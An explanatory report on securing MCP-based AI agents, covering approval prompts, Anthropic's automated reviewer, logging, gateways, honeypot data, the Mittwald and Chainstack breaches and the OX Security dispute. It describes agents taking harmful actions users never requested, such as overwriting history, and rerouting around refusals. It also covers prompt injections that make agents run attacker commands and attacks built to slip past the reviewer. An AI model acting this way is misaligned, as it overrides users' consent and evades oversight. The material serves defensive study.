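A better test is to present a harmful request and count the refusals. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

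This is good evidence that people stop reading approval prompts, though the exact rate may differ in ordinary work. The testers had nothing of their own at risk in the practice environment, so they may have been less careful than developers working on their own code. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, since it was about to replace these prompts with an automated reviewer.

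### Automated reviewers

Anthropic made that reviewer, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same default for most Claude apps. A user who accepts the default has agreed to let software review the tool calls, which is hard to reconcile with explicit consent before each tool runs.

Auto mode lets some actions through without review, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. Most other actions, including calls to outside tools, go to a second model for review. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. The agent therefore can't use its explanations to persuade the reviewer, and text hidden in a tool result, such as a ticket, doesn't reach the reviewer. A quick first check flags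 anything doubtful, and a slower one decides whether to block it. When the reviewer blocks a call, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide.

The reviewer blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester experiment, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that the reviewer had let through. Together they would have caught 943, so the human check added very little here.

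Results were worse on mistakes that agents had made in real work. An earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 such actions from Anthropic's staff. When it missed one, it had usually recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, it took a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history. The same version blocked 0.4% of harmless calls.

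Anthropic also commissioned a test of prompt injection from Trajectory Labs, which gave the agents a web browser through MCP tools. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded when the latest Claude models ran without permission checks, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Attacks built to defeat the reviewer did better. In tests with the safety company Apollo Research, the reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic staff said almost everyone at the company uses the mode. This shows that they trust it, but it isn't independent evidence that it works.

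### An illustrative day at the bookkeeping firm

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the reviewer's error rate. Suppose an employee gives the agent 20 tickets a day, and each ticket takes 12 tool calls: one to read the ticket, eight to search and read the repository, and three to edit code. The agent then makes 20 × 12 = 240 calls a day, of which 60 are edits. It uses four different tools, and the employee needs 10 seconds to read an approval prompt properly.

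| Form of approval | Prompts | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| Once per connection | 2 in total | 20 seconds, once |
| Once per tool | 4 in total | 40 seconds, once |
| Every call | 240 a day | 40 minutes a day |
| Edits only | 60 a day | 10 minutes a day |
| Automated reviewer | Usually none; about one harmless call wrongly blocked a day (240 × 0.4%) | Close to zero |

Suppose that one edit in 1,000 is harmful, or about one every 17 working days. An employee asked to approve every call would see roughly 4,000 prompts in that time. If the employee read each prompt carefully and rejected only the harmful edit, the acceptance rate would be 99.975%, compared with 100% if they approved everything without reading. A manager could not tell from the acceptance rate whether the employee was paying attention.

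The number of prompts also affects how soon attention fades. In Anthropic's experiment, refusals had become rare after 50 prompts. The employee would reach 50 prompts during the fifth ticket of the day if every call needed approval, and during the seventeenth if only edits did. Prompting only for edits would save half an hour and probably leave the employee more alert when reviewing them, but the employee would never see what the agent reads.

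Approving one plan per ticket would require only 20 decisions a day. Even at a minute each, they would take half as long as approving every call. But a plan describes what the agent intends to do, and a ticket it reads afterwards could still cause it to do something different.

### Consent as a safeguard

The best argument for asking users to approve an action is that only they know what they wanted. An access token shows that an edit is permitted, but an automated reviewer has to infer from a few typed sentences whether the user wanted it. Most of the reviewer's mistakes that Anthropic examined were wrong inferences about what the user wanted, which a well-timed question could have settled. Majeed and colleagues add that the model chooses its tool calls while it runs, so nobody can inspect them beforehand as they could with ordinary code. The last chance to intervene is therefore when the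 model makes the call.

Most of the evidence against relying on user consent concerns how people respond to frequent prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts user review as a factor in 105 of its 290 reports, and in 80 of those the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. Frequent prompts can therefore protect people less than occasional ones.

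Anthropic's data from real use provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work. A model graded the harm, and because the data cover only flagged sessions, these percentages aren't rates for ordinary use.

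Each prompt also covers only one call. *Let the Agent Do It?* points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still go beyond the task. Agents are also designed to look for another route when someone refuses a request, so an employee who rejects one edit may soon face a different edit with the same effect. Practitioners' needs in that study suggest that prompts should make clear which resources the agent will touch and whether the user can undo the action.

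Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. These reviews depend on the reviewer's knowledge as well as their attention. A support employee who can't read code is poorly placed to judge a change to the firm's product, even if it is the only approval request they see that day.

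## Recording activity, detecting breaches and responding

Users and automated reviewers both let some harmful calls through, so an operator also needs to be able to find out afterwards what an agent did and on whose behalf, and to limit the damage.

### What a useful record contains

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint) of the result. If the result was a support ticket, for example, an investigator can use the hash to check whether a stored copy matches the one the model received, but cannot recover the ticket's text from it. An operator that keeps only hashes therefore has less customer data in its logs, but it may be unable to find any text that misled the agent if the ticket is later deleted.

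A full record of an edit to the bookkeeping firm's code would cover seven items, which the firm would have to gather from different programs.

| Item | In the bookkeeping firm | Who can usually record it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The employee who gave the task | The host; the code storage service sees only the owner of the token |
| Agent | The desktop application and the model it ran | The host; the server sees the name the client gives |
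| Server | The repository server and its release number | The host |
| Tool | The editing tool | The host and the server |
| Parameters | The file and the new text | The host and the server |
| Result | A confirmation or an error | The host and the server; the storage service keeps the change itself |
| Approval | Whether a person, a standing rule or an automated reviewer let the call through | The host |

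The NSA's list doesn't include approval, but without a record of it the firm couldn't tell an edit that an employee accepted from one that a standing rule allowed.

### Gaps between the logs

Suppose the firm finds a change to its invoice code that nobody remembers requesting. The code storage service's log shows an employee's name, because the agent used that employee's token. The entry would be the same if the employee had made the change by hand, if the agent had made it at the employee's request, or if a stranger's ticket had misled the agent into making it. The repository server's log, if there is one, would show that the change came through an MCP tool. Only the host's log could show which ticket the agent had just read and whether anyone approved the edit.

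Shared credentials make actions harder to trace. If every employee's agent used the same token, investigators couldn't even use the storage service's log to narrow the search to one person. The NSA warns that weak or missing access control in MCP leads to "ambiguous and untraceable access to data and context".

Investigators can sometimes match entries from different logs by their times, but this becomes unreliable when several agents each make a dozen calls a minute. According to Jaiswal, the July 2026 version of MCP standardizes the names of the fields that carry a trace identifier, a number that stays with a request as it passes from one program to the next. An investigator can then search every log for that number instead of comparing times, but only if each program passes the number on and records it. The firm would also have to ask the ticketing company for the entries in its log.

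### The NSA's finding on missing logs

The NSA found that many MCP implementations keep no logs or record only minimal operational data. It attributes this to the specification, which leaves the details to developers. The agency wants logs to show a traceable sequence of actions across sessions and to include the source of each request where web headers reveal it. It also wants them to help detect malformed or repeated requests, failed authorization, and attempts to exceed a role's permissions. It considers missing logs especially harmful where several customers share one server, because an investigator also has to work out whose data an intruder reached.

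The NSA gives no figures for this finding. Majeed and colleagues found that 91% of open-source hosts log at least part of a tool call. This does not necessarily contradict the NSA's finding, because they looked only at hosts and counted partial logs. A log that recorded only a tool's name would be of little use in the invoice example.

Logs also have to reach someone who will look at them. The NSA recommends sending them to the organisation's existing security monitoring system, where analysts can watch for unexpected tool calls or unusual patterns of messages.

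### The end of the protocol's own logging feature

MCP's logging feature lets a server send log messages to the client. The maintainers deprecated it in July 2026, so it still works but new software shouldn't use it. According to Model Context Protocol's register of deprecated features, the earliest they can remove it is in the first version released on or after 28 July 2027. Under their schedule of March and September releases, that would be September 2027. The official Python library now warns developers the first time their program uses the feature, and the Model Context Protocol documentation says the maintainers chose a type of warning that Python doesn't hide.

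The maintainers suggest two replacements. Local servers can write to `stderr`, which programs normally use for error messages. Wider monitoring can use OpenTelemetry, an open standard for collecting logs and traces from many programs in one system. A commentary published by the Agentic AI Foundation welcomes the change as a sign that MCP is "narrowing its responsibilities".

The loss for oversight is fairly small, because the feature was never an audit log. A server's author decided what it sent, and a dishonest author could have it send nothing. But the feature gave customers a standard way to receive messages from a server they didn't run. With OpenTelemetry, a remote server's records would normally go to its operator's monitoring system, so the bookkeeping firm would see the ticketing company's records only if the ticketing company agreed to share them.

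### What a gateway can see

A gateway can record calls in one place, even those from hosts that keep no records. A gateway that reads only the headers of requests to remote servers could record that an employee's agent called `get_ticket`, but not which ticket it read, because the parameters are in the body of the message. A gateway that parses the whole message can record the parameters and the result, and block a call based on its contents.

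A gateway between a client and a server receives only part of the exchange. The employee's original request and the approval prompt normally stay inside the host, so the gateway can't detect whether anyone agreed to a call. Some actions also bypass the gateway entirely.

| Route | Why the gateway misses it |
|---|---|
| A local server | It exchanges messages directly with the host on the same computer |
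| A remote server that an employee added | The client connects straight to the server's address, unless the network blocks it |
| The host's built-in tools | A built-in file reader or command line doesn't need MCP |
| A server's own requests to other systems | They start on the far side of the gateway |

At the bookkeeping firm, a gateway would record every ticket the agent reads but none of its edits to the repository, because the repository server runs on each employee's computer. The firm could force remote traffic through the gateway by blocking all other routes out of its network. To record the edits, it would need to move the repository server to a shared machine or collect logs from each computer.

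### The gateway as a target

A gateway that connects to many systems needs credentials for all of them. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that mainly connects applications to the companies that supply AI models, but can also connect agents to MCP servers. The security company Wiz points out in *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* that one LiteLLM installation can hold keys for every model supplier it uses, have permissions in the operator's cloud account and reach internal services through MCP. An intruder who takes over the gateway may gain all of this access.

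Many operators protect their gateways poorly. Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways exposed to the internet, and 294 of them (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). The figure doesn't cover gateways inside private networks, whose operators may be more careful or may rely on the network to keep strangers out. Another gateway, Bifrost, had a critical flaw that let outsiders run commands on it if its operator had left the management login switched off. Its developers have fixed the flaw, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Bifrost AI Gateway Flaw Lets Attackers Run Commands Without Credentials* (2026).

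In August, Microsoft (2026) described a break-in at a real LiteLLM gateway. Microsoft is highly confident that the intruders entered through the gateway's exposed interface, and it considers the attack consistent with a flaw in the feature for testing connections to MCP servers. The intruders stole keys for model providers, installed software to mine cryptocurrency and left themselves a way to return. They also read the gateway's database, which included keys that the gateway had issued to its users.

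Microsoft advises operators to protect a gateway as strictly as their most sensitive store of secrets. They should require a login on every interface, keep management pages off the public internet and give each team its own key with a spending limit. They should keep model suppliers' keys in a dedicated secrets store, so that an intruder who can read the gateway's settings won't find them there.

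Without a gateway, credentials would often be spread over many laptops, and a thief who broke into one would usually get only one employee's access. A gateway makes the worst possible breach much larger, but it also lets the operator monitor activity and cut off access in one place. This favours a gateway for an operator with the staff to maintain it. A small firm that installs one and leaves the example key in place would probably be safer without it.

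### Attacks on decoy servers

Security companies run honeypots, which are decoy systems that record what attackers do. GreyNoise set up three kinds of MCP honeypot: one open to anyone, one that required a key, and one that imitated a developer's server with a key left exposed on purpose. None of them recorded an MCP-specific attack in late 2025, according to mbgsec's *What GreyNoise Learned from Deploying MCP Honeypots* (2025). GreyNoise didn't even observe security companies scanning for MCP servers, which the post describes as strange.

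Pillar Security soon reported much more activity. Techzine reported that the company's decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day, which implies about 36 days of recording. Pillar linked the attacks to a campaign whose operators found exposed AI systems, checked that they worked and made money from access to them. Its count combines attacks on language models with attacks on MCP servers, so the number aimed at MCP could be much smaller.

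Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM and several other AI products for 90 days. Attackers exploited two MCP-related flaws, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2 September 2026). One let anybody use LiteLLM's MCP gateway, because the software treated a failed login as a login with no restrictions. The other was in the feature for testing MCP connections, which ran commands without checking them. In June 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the second flaw to its list of flaws under active attack.

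Both flaws were in the gateway, although Wiz describes the incidents as attacks on MCP servers. In one attack, the intruders installed mining software and made the connection test appear to succeed, so an administrator who saw only the test result would have had no reason for concern. Wiz therefore recommends monitoring which programs a server starts. An AI server that opens a command line is suspicious no matter how the intruder got in.

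Attackers also sent prompt injections to agents on other decoys. The injected text apparently contained an instruction to run a command that would contact an address the attacker controlled, so the attacker would know the agent had obeyed. Wiz didn't capture the wording and inferred it from the programs that ran afterwards and from published examples of such attacks.

| Decoys | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
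| GreyNoise | Reported November 2025 | No MCP-specific attacks |
| Pillar Security | December 2025 to January 2026 | 35,000 sessions against language models and MCP servers |
| Wiz | 90 days, reported by September 2026 | No total given |

Together these results show that attackers now exploit MCP features on the open internet. They don't show how quickly such attacks are growing, because each company used different decoys. GreyNoise imitated MCP servers, while the MCP attacks Wiz saw targeted known flaws in a popular gateway. Decoys on the internet also can't measure attacks on local servers or on servers inside companies. Wiz sells products that detect these attacks, though CISA's listing supports Wiz's claim that attackers were exploiting at least one of the flaws.

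### The Mittwald breach

Mittwald, a German company that hosts websites mostly for web agencies, offered an MCP server that let customers connect AI assistants to its control panel, mStudio. In autumn 2026 an attacker used a flaw in that server to get into 56 customer projects. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mittwald*, and David (2026), in *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach*, report the dates from Mittwald's own account and status page.

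| Date (2026) | The attacker | Mittwald |
|---|---|---|
| 21 October | Tests a flaw in the MCP server for the first time | |
| From 23 October | Behaves like an ordinary customer, opens test accounts and tries simple attacks | |
| 27 October | Opens another account and exploits the flaw five minutes later | |
| 4 November | | Notices unusual behaviour, locks the attacker's first account and switches off the MCP server |
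| 5 November | | Blocks projects with traces of the attack; disables mStudio logins and SSH, a way to control a server remotely; informs the authorities |
| 6 November | | Completes its examination of the 56 projects and finds no others in repeated scans |
| 7 November | | Restores mStudio and SSH and publishes its account |
| Night before 12 November | Attacks again, through a flaw in the company's website | Takes the website offline and shuts down mStudio, SSH and the customer centre |
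| 13 November | | Restores all of them but keeps the MCP server off |

The attacker stole session tokens, not passwords. A session token is a credential that a service issues after someone logs in, so that they don't have to log in again for every action. Anyone with a stolen token could open every project its owner could. As David points out, two-factor authentication doesn't prevent this, because the service checks the second factor before issuing the token.

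Oversight failed first in the server and then in detection. Mittwald's discovery came eight days after the first use of the flaw and two weeks after the first test. Mittwald says the attacker disguised the preparations as normal customer behaviour. Stolen tokens would also have helped with the disguise, since an action taken with a customer's token can look much like the customer's own.

Mittwald revoked all session tokens and blocked API keys, the credentials that customers' programs use. It emailed the customers who had used the MCP server and told anyone who had used it after 27 October to assume the attacker had compromised their account. These customers had to change their password, delete any keys and SSH users they didn't recognise, and replace the credentials for databases, email and outside services stored in their projects. Because agencies manage sites for other businesses, Mittwald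 also gave them template messages to send to their clients.

Mittwald found no sign that anyone had published customer data, and it tells affected customers individually whether the attacker retrieved files, databases or mailboxes. The second attack didn't go through the MCP server, and Mittwald found no sign that it reached internal systems. The company still shut down its customer systems as a precaution, but hosted websites and mailboxes kept running.

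The cause is still unclear. Martin (2026), in *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host*, reports that the flaw could have been in Mittwald's own code or in the open-source MCP libraries. If it was in a library, other servers may have the same flaw, and their operators need to know. Mittwald promised a detailed account for the week of 9 November. It had not published one by 13 November and doesn't appear to have done so since.

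Mittwald also believes that the attacker used AI tools. Its only published evidence is the speed of the attack. Its logs sometimes show just seconds between steps that would take a person much longer, but an ordinary script can work that quickly too. When a reporter asked how Mittwald could tell AI from a script, the company didn't immediately respond, according to Martin. Cornelißen later wrote that it couldn't draw a clear line between them, so the use of AI is possible but unproven. The bursts of activity might have served as an early warning whatever their cause, but Mittwald hasn't said whether any system was monitoring for them.

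### The Chainstack breach

Chainstack runs blockchain nodes, the computers that make up a cryptocurrency network, for other companies. An attacker got into its systems during the same weeks as the Mittwald breach, but through a forgotten password. The details below come from Chainstack's 10 November update, as reported in EconoTimes' *Chainstack Breach May Have Exposed Customer Account Data* (2026).

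On 26 October the attacker entered a test installation of Grafana, the dashboard program, which still had its default administrator password. Grafana can pass requests on to other systems, and the attacker used this to reach services inside Chainstack's network. One of them was an MCP server that required no login and had full administrator rights over the development cluster, the machines on which Chainstack builds and tests its software. The attacker later obtained machine identities, the credentials programs use to prove who they are to one another. The attacker used these to reach parts of the production systems, which serve customers, on 29 October. A key for the company's private network then gave the attacker a route to the database network.

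Chainstack blocked the attacker's access on 31 October and finished its investigation on 2 November. The attacker had queried a database that contained customers' names, email addresses and password hashes. Chainstack found no evidence that the attacker had read the credentials for customers' nodes, but it treated them as exposed because the attacker had reached the systems that stored them. It asked customers to reset their passwords, replace their node credentials and, if they used its API, create new keys. It found no changes to customers' nodes, and its services ran without interruption.

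The MCP server's contribution is harder to judge than at Mittwald. The attacker didn't get into the network through it, and a private-network key provided the route to the database. The server's administrator rights could have given the attacker the machine identities, but EconoTimes doesn't say where those identities came from. If they came from the server, it was the main link between a test system and real customers' data. Otherwise, the attacker might have reached production without it.

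Either way, both settings were mistakes. A login requirement would have stopped a stranger from using the server, and narrower permissions would have limited what the stranger could do with it. An internal scan of the kind the NSA recommends should have detected an MCP server without a login. Changing the default password would have kept the attacker from getting in this way. Chainstack found no sign that the attacker exploited a software vulnerability, so no update from a server vendor would have prevented the breach. The breach also has no apparent connection to the flaws Pillar Security found in Grafana's own MCP server.

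Chainstack was more specific about AI than Mittwald, concluding with high confidence that the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates agents based on language models. The company added that this identifies the software, not the person who ran it. Naming a program is a stronger claim than pointing to unusual speed, but EconoTimes doesn't report Chainstack's evidence.

### How the two responses differed

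| | Mittwald | Chainstack |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the MCP server | The entrance, and the source of the stolen tokens | An internal service the attacker reached after entry |
| First successful access to detection | 8 days | Not stated; at most 5 days |
| First successful access to closing the entrance | 8 days | 5 days |
| Credentials the company cancelled | All session tokens; API keys as a precaution | Not stated |
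| Credentials customers had to replace | mStudio passwords, and credentials for outside services stored in projects | Passwords, node credentials and API keys |
| Notice to customers | Public account 3 days after detection; emails to those affected | Update 10 days after blocking access |
| Interruption | mStudio and SSH unavailable twice | None |

The delays aren't directly comparable. Chainstack's update of 10 November may not have been its first message to customers, and EconoTimes doesn't report when the company discovered the attack. Mittwald published its account before it understood everything that had happened, so its customers could start replacing credentials sooner, though they still didn't know what the flaw was.

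Mittwald had to switch off the MCP server because the attacker stole tokens there. It also had to revoke the stolen tokens, since switching off the server would not cancel them. An attacker who had used a stolen token to add a new SSH user could still log in after the token was revoked, and one who had copied a database password could still use it. Only the customers knew which SSH users they had created, so Mittwald needed their help to finish the clean-up.

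At Chainstack, switching off the MCP server would have left the way in through Grafana open and any stolen machine identities valid. The company had to trace the whole route from the test installation to the database and block each part. It also had to decide which credentials to replace without proof that anyone had read them. Treating all reachable credentials as stolen creates work for customers, but it is safer unless complete logs can rule out theft.

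Microsoft also advises operators to replace every credential associated with a gateway after a break-in. This takes longest for the most useful gateways, because they have the most connections. With an inventory of the systems each server or gateway can reach, the operator would at least know where to start.

The second attack on Mittwald came five days after the company had restored its systems. It used an entirely different flaw, so fixing the first one did not prevent it. Mittwald had shut down the same systems a week earlier, which helped at least in that it already knew its customers' websites would keep running.

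Good records also help the customers of a company that has had a breach. Suppose the bookkeeping firm's ticketing company announced that someone had stolen session tokens over eight days. The firm would need to know which employees had connected to the ticket server in that time and which calls their agents had made. If the ticketing company's log contained 260 calls under one employee's name on a given day, and the log on that employee's computer contained 240, the firm would have 20 calls to investigate. Without the second log, it would have to treat all 260 as suspect.

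## How responsibility is divided among maintainers, vendors, operators and users

It makes sense to hold a party responsible only for what it was able to change. Several parties contribute to every tool call, and after a failure each can usually name something that another should have done. The bookkeeping firm, for example, can look for suspicious calls in its own log, but it can't repair the ticketing company's server or rewrite the protocol.

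### Who can change what

| Party | Can change | Can't change |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | The protocol's rules; the defaults in the official libraries | Whether developers follow optional rules or install the latest library |
| Host vendor | Approval screens; isolation of local servers; the list of servers in its directory | The code of other companies' servers |
| Server vendor | The server's code; the tools it offers; the scopes it requests | What the model does with a tool's results |
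| Operator | Which servers staff may use; configuration, network limits and monitoring | Flaws in software it didn't write |
| User | The individual request; the answer to each approval prompt | Most of what happens between prompts |

Some controls involve several parties. When someone connects Claude to a remote server, the server lists the scopes it requires, the user grants them, and Anthropic stores the resulting token in its own vault. If the token allows too much access, the server vendor requested too much and the user agreed to it. On Anthropic's business plans, an account owner must also add the server before colleagues can connect, so the operator can refuse as well.

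The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol limit their responsibilities. The project's security group leaves instructions for securing a particular host to that host's documentation. The *Security Policy* for the project's reference servers describes them as teaching examples that aren't ready for production and excludes them from the vulnerability reporting process. An operator who installs one takes on work that a server vendor would normally do.

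### The case for each party

The argument for leaving security to implementers is that MCP connects systems too varied for uniform rules. A weather server and a server that deletes customer records use the same kinds of messages, but a rule strict enough for the second would needlessly restrict the first, and developers might respond by abandoning the standard. Developers also write local servers in many languages and start them in many ways, so any fixed list of permitted programs would block some legitimate ones.

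The opposing argument is that developers tend to keep the default settings, so the people who choose the defaults decide for thousands of others. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a post on a security blog, counts more than 32,000 code repositories that depend on the official Python library or on products built with it. If adding the same missing check took one hour per repository, it would take one person about 18 years of work to add it to all of them. The maintainers could write the check once, and they would probably write it better than a developer who has never thought about the problem.

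Operators have the best claim to decide how data is handled, because only they can see which servers their agent uses together. The bookkeeping firm also knows which repository contains the product and how much harm a bad edit would do, and it can switch off a server without waiting for a vendor.

Users should keep the final say because only they know what they asked for. It is also unfair to hold employees responsible for an action they had no chance to refuse. But people stop reading prompts when they see too many, so these reasons are stronger for requiring approval of a few important decisions than of every call.

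The four arguments are mostly compatible because they concern different decisions, but they conflict over what should happen when nobody has made a choice. The NSA writes that secure defaults have to come both from careful implementation and good coding practice and from clearer protocol specifications and better validation tools.

### The dispute between OX Security and Anthropic

In April 2026 the security company OX Security publicly accused Anthropic of building a serious weakness into MCP. Four OX researchers had worked on the subject since November 2025, according to Dumbris (2026).

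The dispute is about how a host starts a local server. The official libraries run whichever program the configuration names without checking it. This is harmless while only trusted people can edit the configuration, but some applications let outsiders influence it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* calls the libraries' behavior "an architectural design decision" rather than a coding error, and argues that every developer who uses the libraries unknowingly inherits the risk.

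OX published three figures for the scale of the problem.

| Figure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Over 150 million | Downloads of affected software | Counts some installations more than once |
| Over 7,000 | Servers on the open internet | OX's summary calls them "publicly accessible", which doesn't mean that an outsider could take over each one |
| Up to 200,000 | Vulnerable installations in total | An upper limit, and the summary doesn't explain how OX reached it |

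The first figure seems to be the sum of flyingpenguin's download counts of 73 million for the official Python library, 57 million for the gateway LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, a toolkit for building servers. These total 152 million, but LiteLLM and FastMCP both depend on the official library, so installing either one can count as two downloads. For the second figure, flyingpenguin gives an exact count of 7,374 servers, found through the search engine Shodan, and describes them all as confirmed vulnerable. The third figure is about 27 times that count.

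OX's tests are better evidence than its totals. Its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms and sent developers more than 30 reports. OX listed ten affected products, most with a critical rating. Three of the ten had a fix when OX published the list. The tests show that well-known software had the weakness, but not how many installations had it.

OX first contacted Anthropic on 7 January 2026. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was an explicit part of how local servers work, and added, "we believe that this design does represent a secure default." According to OX, Anthropic also said that developers were responsible for checking the input, and didn't object when OX announced it would publish.

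flyingpenguin quotes similar answers from other companies. FastMCP did not consider the behaviour a vulnerability. LangChain, maker of a popular toolkit for building agents, said application developers must check untrusted input. The code editor Cursor pointed out that users must accept any change to the configuration. Google called it a known issue in its Gemini command-line tool and planned no fix soon. flyingpenguin reads this agreement as a shared blind spot. It could also mean that the design is normal for this kind of software, although agreeing with OX would have meant extra work for all of these companies.

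Two of OX's examples support different views of who is responsible. OX found 915 installations of LangFlow, a program for building agents, on the open internet. flyingpenguin concedes that LangFlow was designed for local use, so one could blame the operators who put it online. The developers of a similar program, Flowise, had followed Anthropic's advice and filtered the input, but OX still got past the filter. OX concludes that developers can't solve the problem on their own.

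OX proposed four changes:

- Start a server only from a published manifest, a fixed description of the program, and not from free text.
- Allow only programs on an approved list, so that the libraries block high-risk ones by default.
- Require developers to switch on a clearly named "dangerous mode" before start-up settings can vary.
- Have directories demand manifests signed by developers whose identity someone has verified.

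The Flowise case also weakens the second proposal, because Flowise's filter already allowed only specific commands. Manifests would be harder to get around, but every server author would have to write one. The third proposal is the hardest to argue against, since it keeps the feature and only requires a deliberate choice. Anthropic declined all four, and the reply that flyingpenguin quotes contains no separate reason for rejecting the third.

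If the libraries were changed, developers would still have to install the new version and release an update of their own product, so OX's claim that a single change would protect everyone "instantly" is too optimistic. When the maintainers repaired the Python library's handling of credentials in September, upgrading alone did not fix the problem for two login methods. OX also has a commercial interest, as it now sells detection of the pattern it reported.

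The later changes were mostly to documents. After OX's first report, Anthropic added a warning to the official security notes that developers should use this kind of local connection with caution. The Model Context Protocol security policy now refers to a written trust model and a list of intended behaviours that don't count as vulnerabilities. One of the most common entries concerns attacks over the local connection. These changes make the maintainers' position easier to find, but a developer who never reads the policy gets the same default as before. A technical change is still possible, since the maintainers' security group lists the isolation of local servers as a topic it shares with another working group.

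OX may have been addressing the wrong party. Anthropic had given MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware notes, though OX describes it as a standard that Anthropic maintains. MCP's core maintainers include people from other companies. Anthropic could refuse on its own behalf, but by then any change to the specification was up to the maintainers as a group.

*MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that OX has since analyzed more than 15,000 MCP servers and found security shortcomings.

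### Duties under the July 2026 specification

A second dispute concerns the version of MCP that removed sessions. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that this version "shifts enforcement from the protocol to your endpoints and developers". Kale, who has built agent systems on MCP for two years, thinks most coverage missed this shift because it treated the release as a way to handle more traffic.

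Before the release, the network company Akamai said the new version would remove several old risks, including session takeover and unexpected prompts from servers, but warned that the new features would create others if developers didn't secure them. The resulting work falls on different parties.

| Change | Benefit | New work | Who has to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sessions | Nobody can take over a session | Check permission for every request | Server vendor; operator of a gateway |
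| Identifiers carry information between calls | Any copy of a server can answer | Check that each identifier belongs to the caller | Server vendor |
| Tool names in message headers | Gateways can filter by name | Check that the header matches the message | Server vendor; operator of a gateway |
| Interactive pages inside the host | Users get forms and charts | Keep harmful content out of the pages, and contain any that gets in | Server vendor; host vendor |
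| Long-running tasks | Work survives an interruption | Tie each task to its owner and limit how much it can use | Server vendor |

Suppose the ticketing company lets agents prepare a large export of tickets and collect it later with an identifier. If its server gives the export to anyone who has the identifier, a stranger who gets hold of the identifier could collect the bookkeeping firm's data. The ticketing company has to check who is asking. The firm can't add this check and may not know that the server uses identifiers.

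Kale is right that checking every caller matters more now, but careful developers already had to do it. The old protocol didn't really do it for them, as the flaw in Grafana's handling of session numbers showed. The new version removes something careless developers relied on by mistake, so the check may feel like a new duty to them. The checks on headers, interactive pages and long tasks are more clearly new.

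McCaffrey, a Microsoft engineer and one of MCP's core maintainers, argues in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (2026) that the release brings MCP's login rules into line with how companies already use OAuth. Clients must now check who issued a login reply, which she says closes "an entire class of mix-up attacks". Employers can also control centrally, through their identity provider, who may use which server. Both changes reduce the number of decisions that individual developers could get wrong.

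Her claim about mix-up attacks goes too far, because login services still don't have to identify themselves in the reply. Authorization as a whole also remains optional, although SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), a summary of Akamai's findings, states that the version "mandates OAuth 2.1". A server vendor can therefore follow the July rules and still let anyone in.

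Kale and McCaffrey largely describe different parts of the specification. The maintainers have taken over login decisions that developers used to make, but have left developers, chiefly server vendors, more of the responsibility for handling information that lasts from one call to the next. Operators get new work mainly if they run a gateway or write their own servers. A firm that only connects to other companies' servers has little to configure, but it has more reason to ask those companies how they check identifiers.

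### What hosts and directories promise

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a directory of servers for their own hosts, and the maintainers run the official registry. The three differ in how much they review, but none accepts responsibility for what a third party's server does.

| | Anthropic's directory | OpenAI's directory | Official registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Automatic scan of every server; a working test of each tool for some | Identity of the developer; tool descriptions and labels | Control of the account or domain in the server's name |
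| Disclaimers | Verification isn't a security audit; no duty to monitor | Third-party apps unverified and used at the customer's risk; no duty to monitor | No guarantee of accuracy or safety |
| Duties of server vendors | Label every tool; investigate reported vulnerabilities; cover claims against Anthropic | Maintain reasonable security; report breaches promptly; cover claims against OpenAI | Publish no malware, spam or false claims of affiliation |

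Anthropic scans each new server automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. If its system flags a server as highly useful to customers, staff may test every tool and award a "Verified" label. Because this closer review depends on usefulness, a rarely used server with access to sensitive data may get only the automatic scan.

Anthropic has also changed its description of the better label, which marks verified servers. An earlier version of *Connector verification* said that staff had reviewed these servers "for quality and security". The current version says that staff tested the tools for quality and compatibility, that verification "isn't a security audit", and that developers can change their tools after the review. Anthropic doesn't explain whether the review changed or only its description, but an operator who approved a server because of the old wording should reassess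 it.

Server vendors must meet many conditions before Anthropic accepts their servers. Its policy bans hidden instructions and requires descriptions that match what each tool does. It also requires OAuth for remote servers that need a login, which is stricter than the protocol. Anthropic rejects any tool that mixes reading with writing, so that a host can treat the two differently. Anthropic tells developers that missing tool labels are the most common problem, accounting for 30% of rejections.

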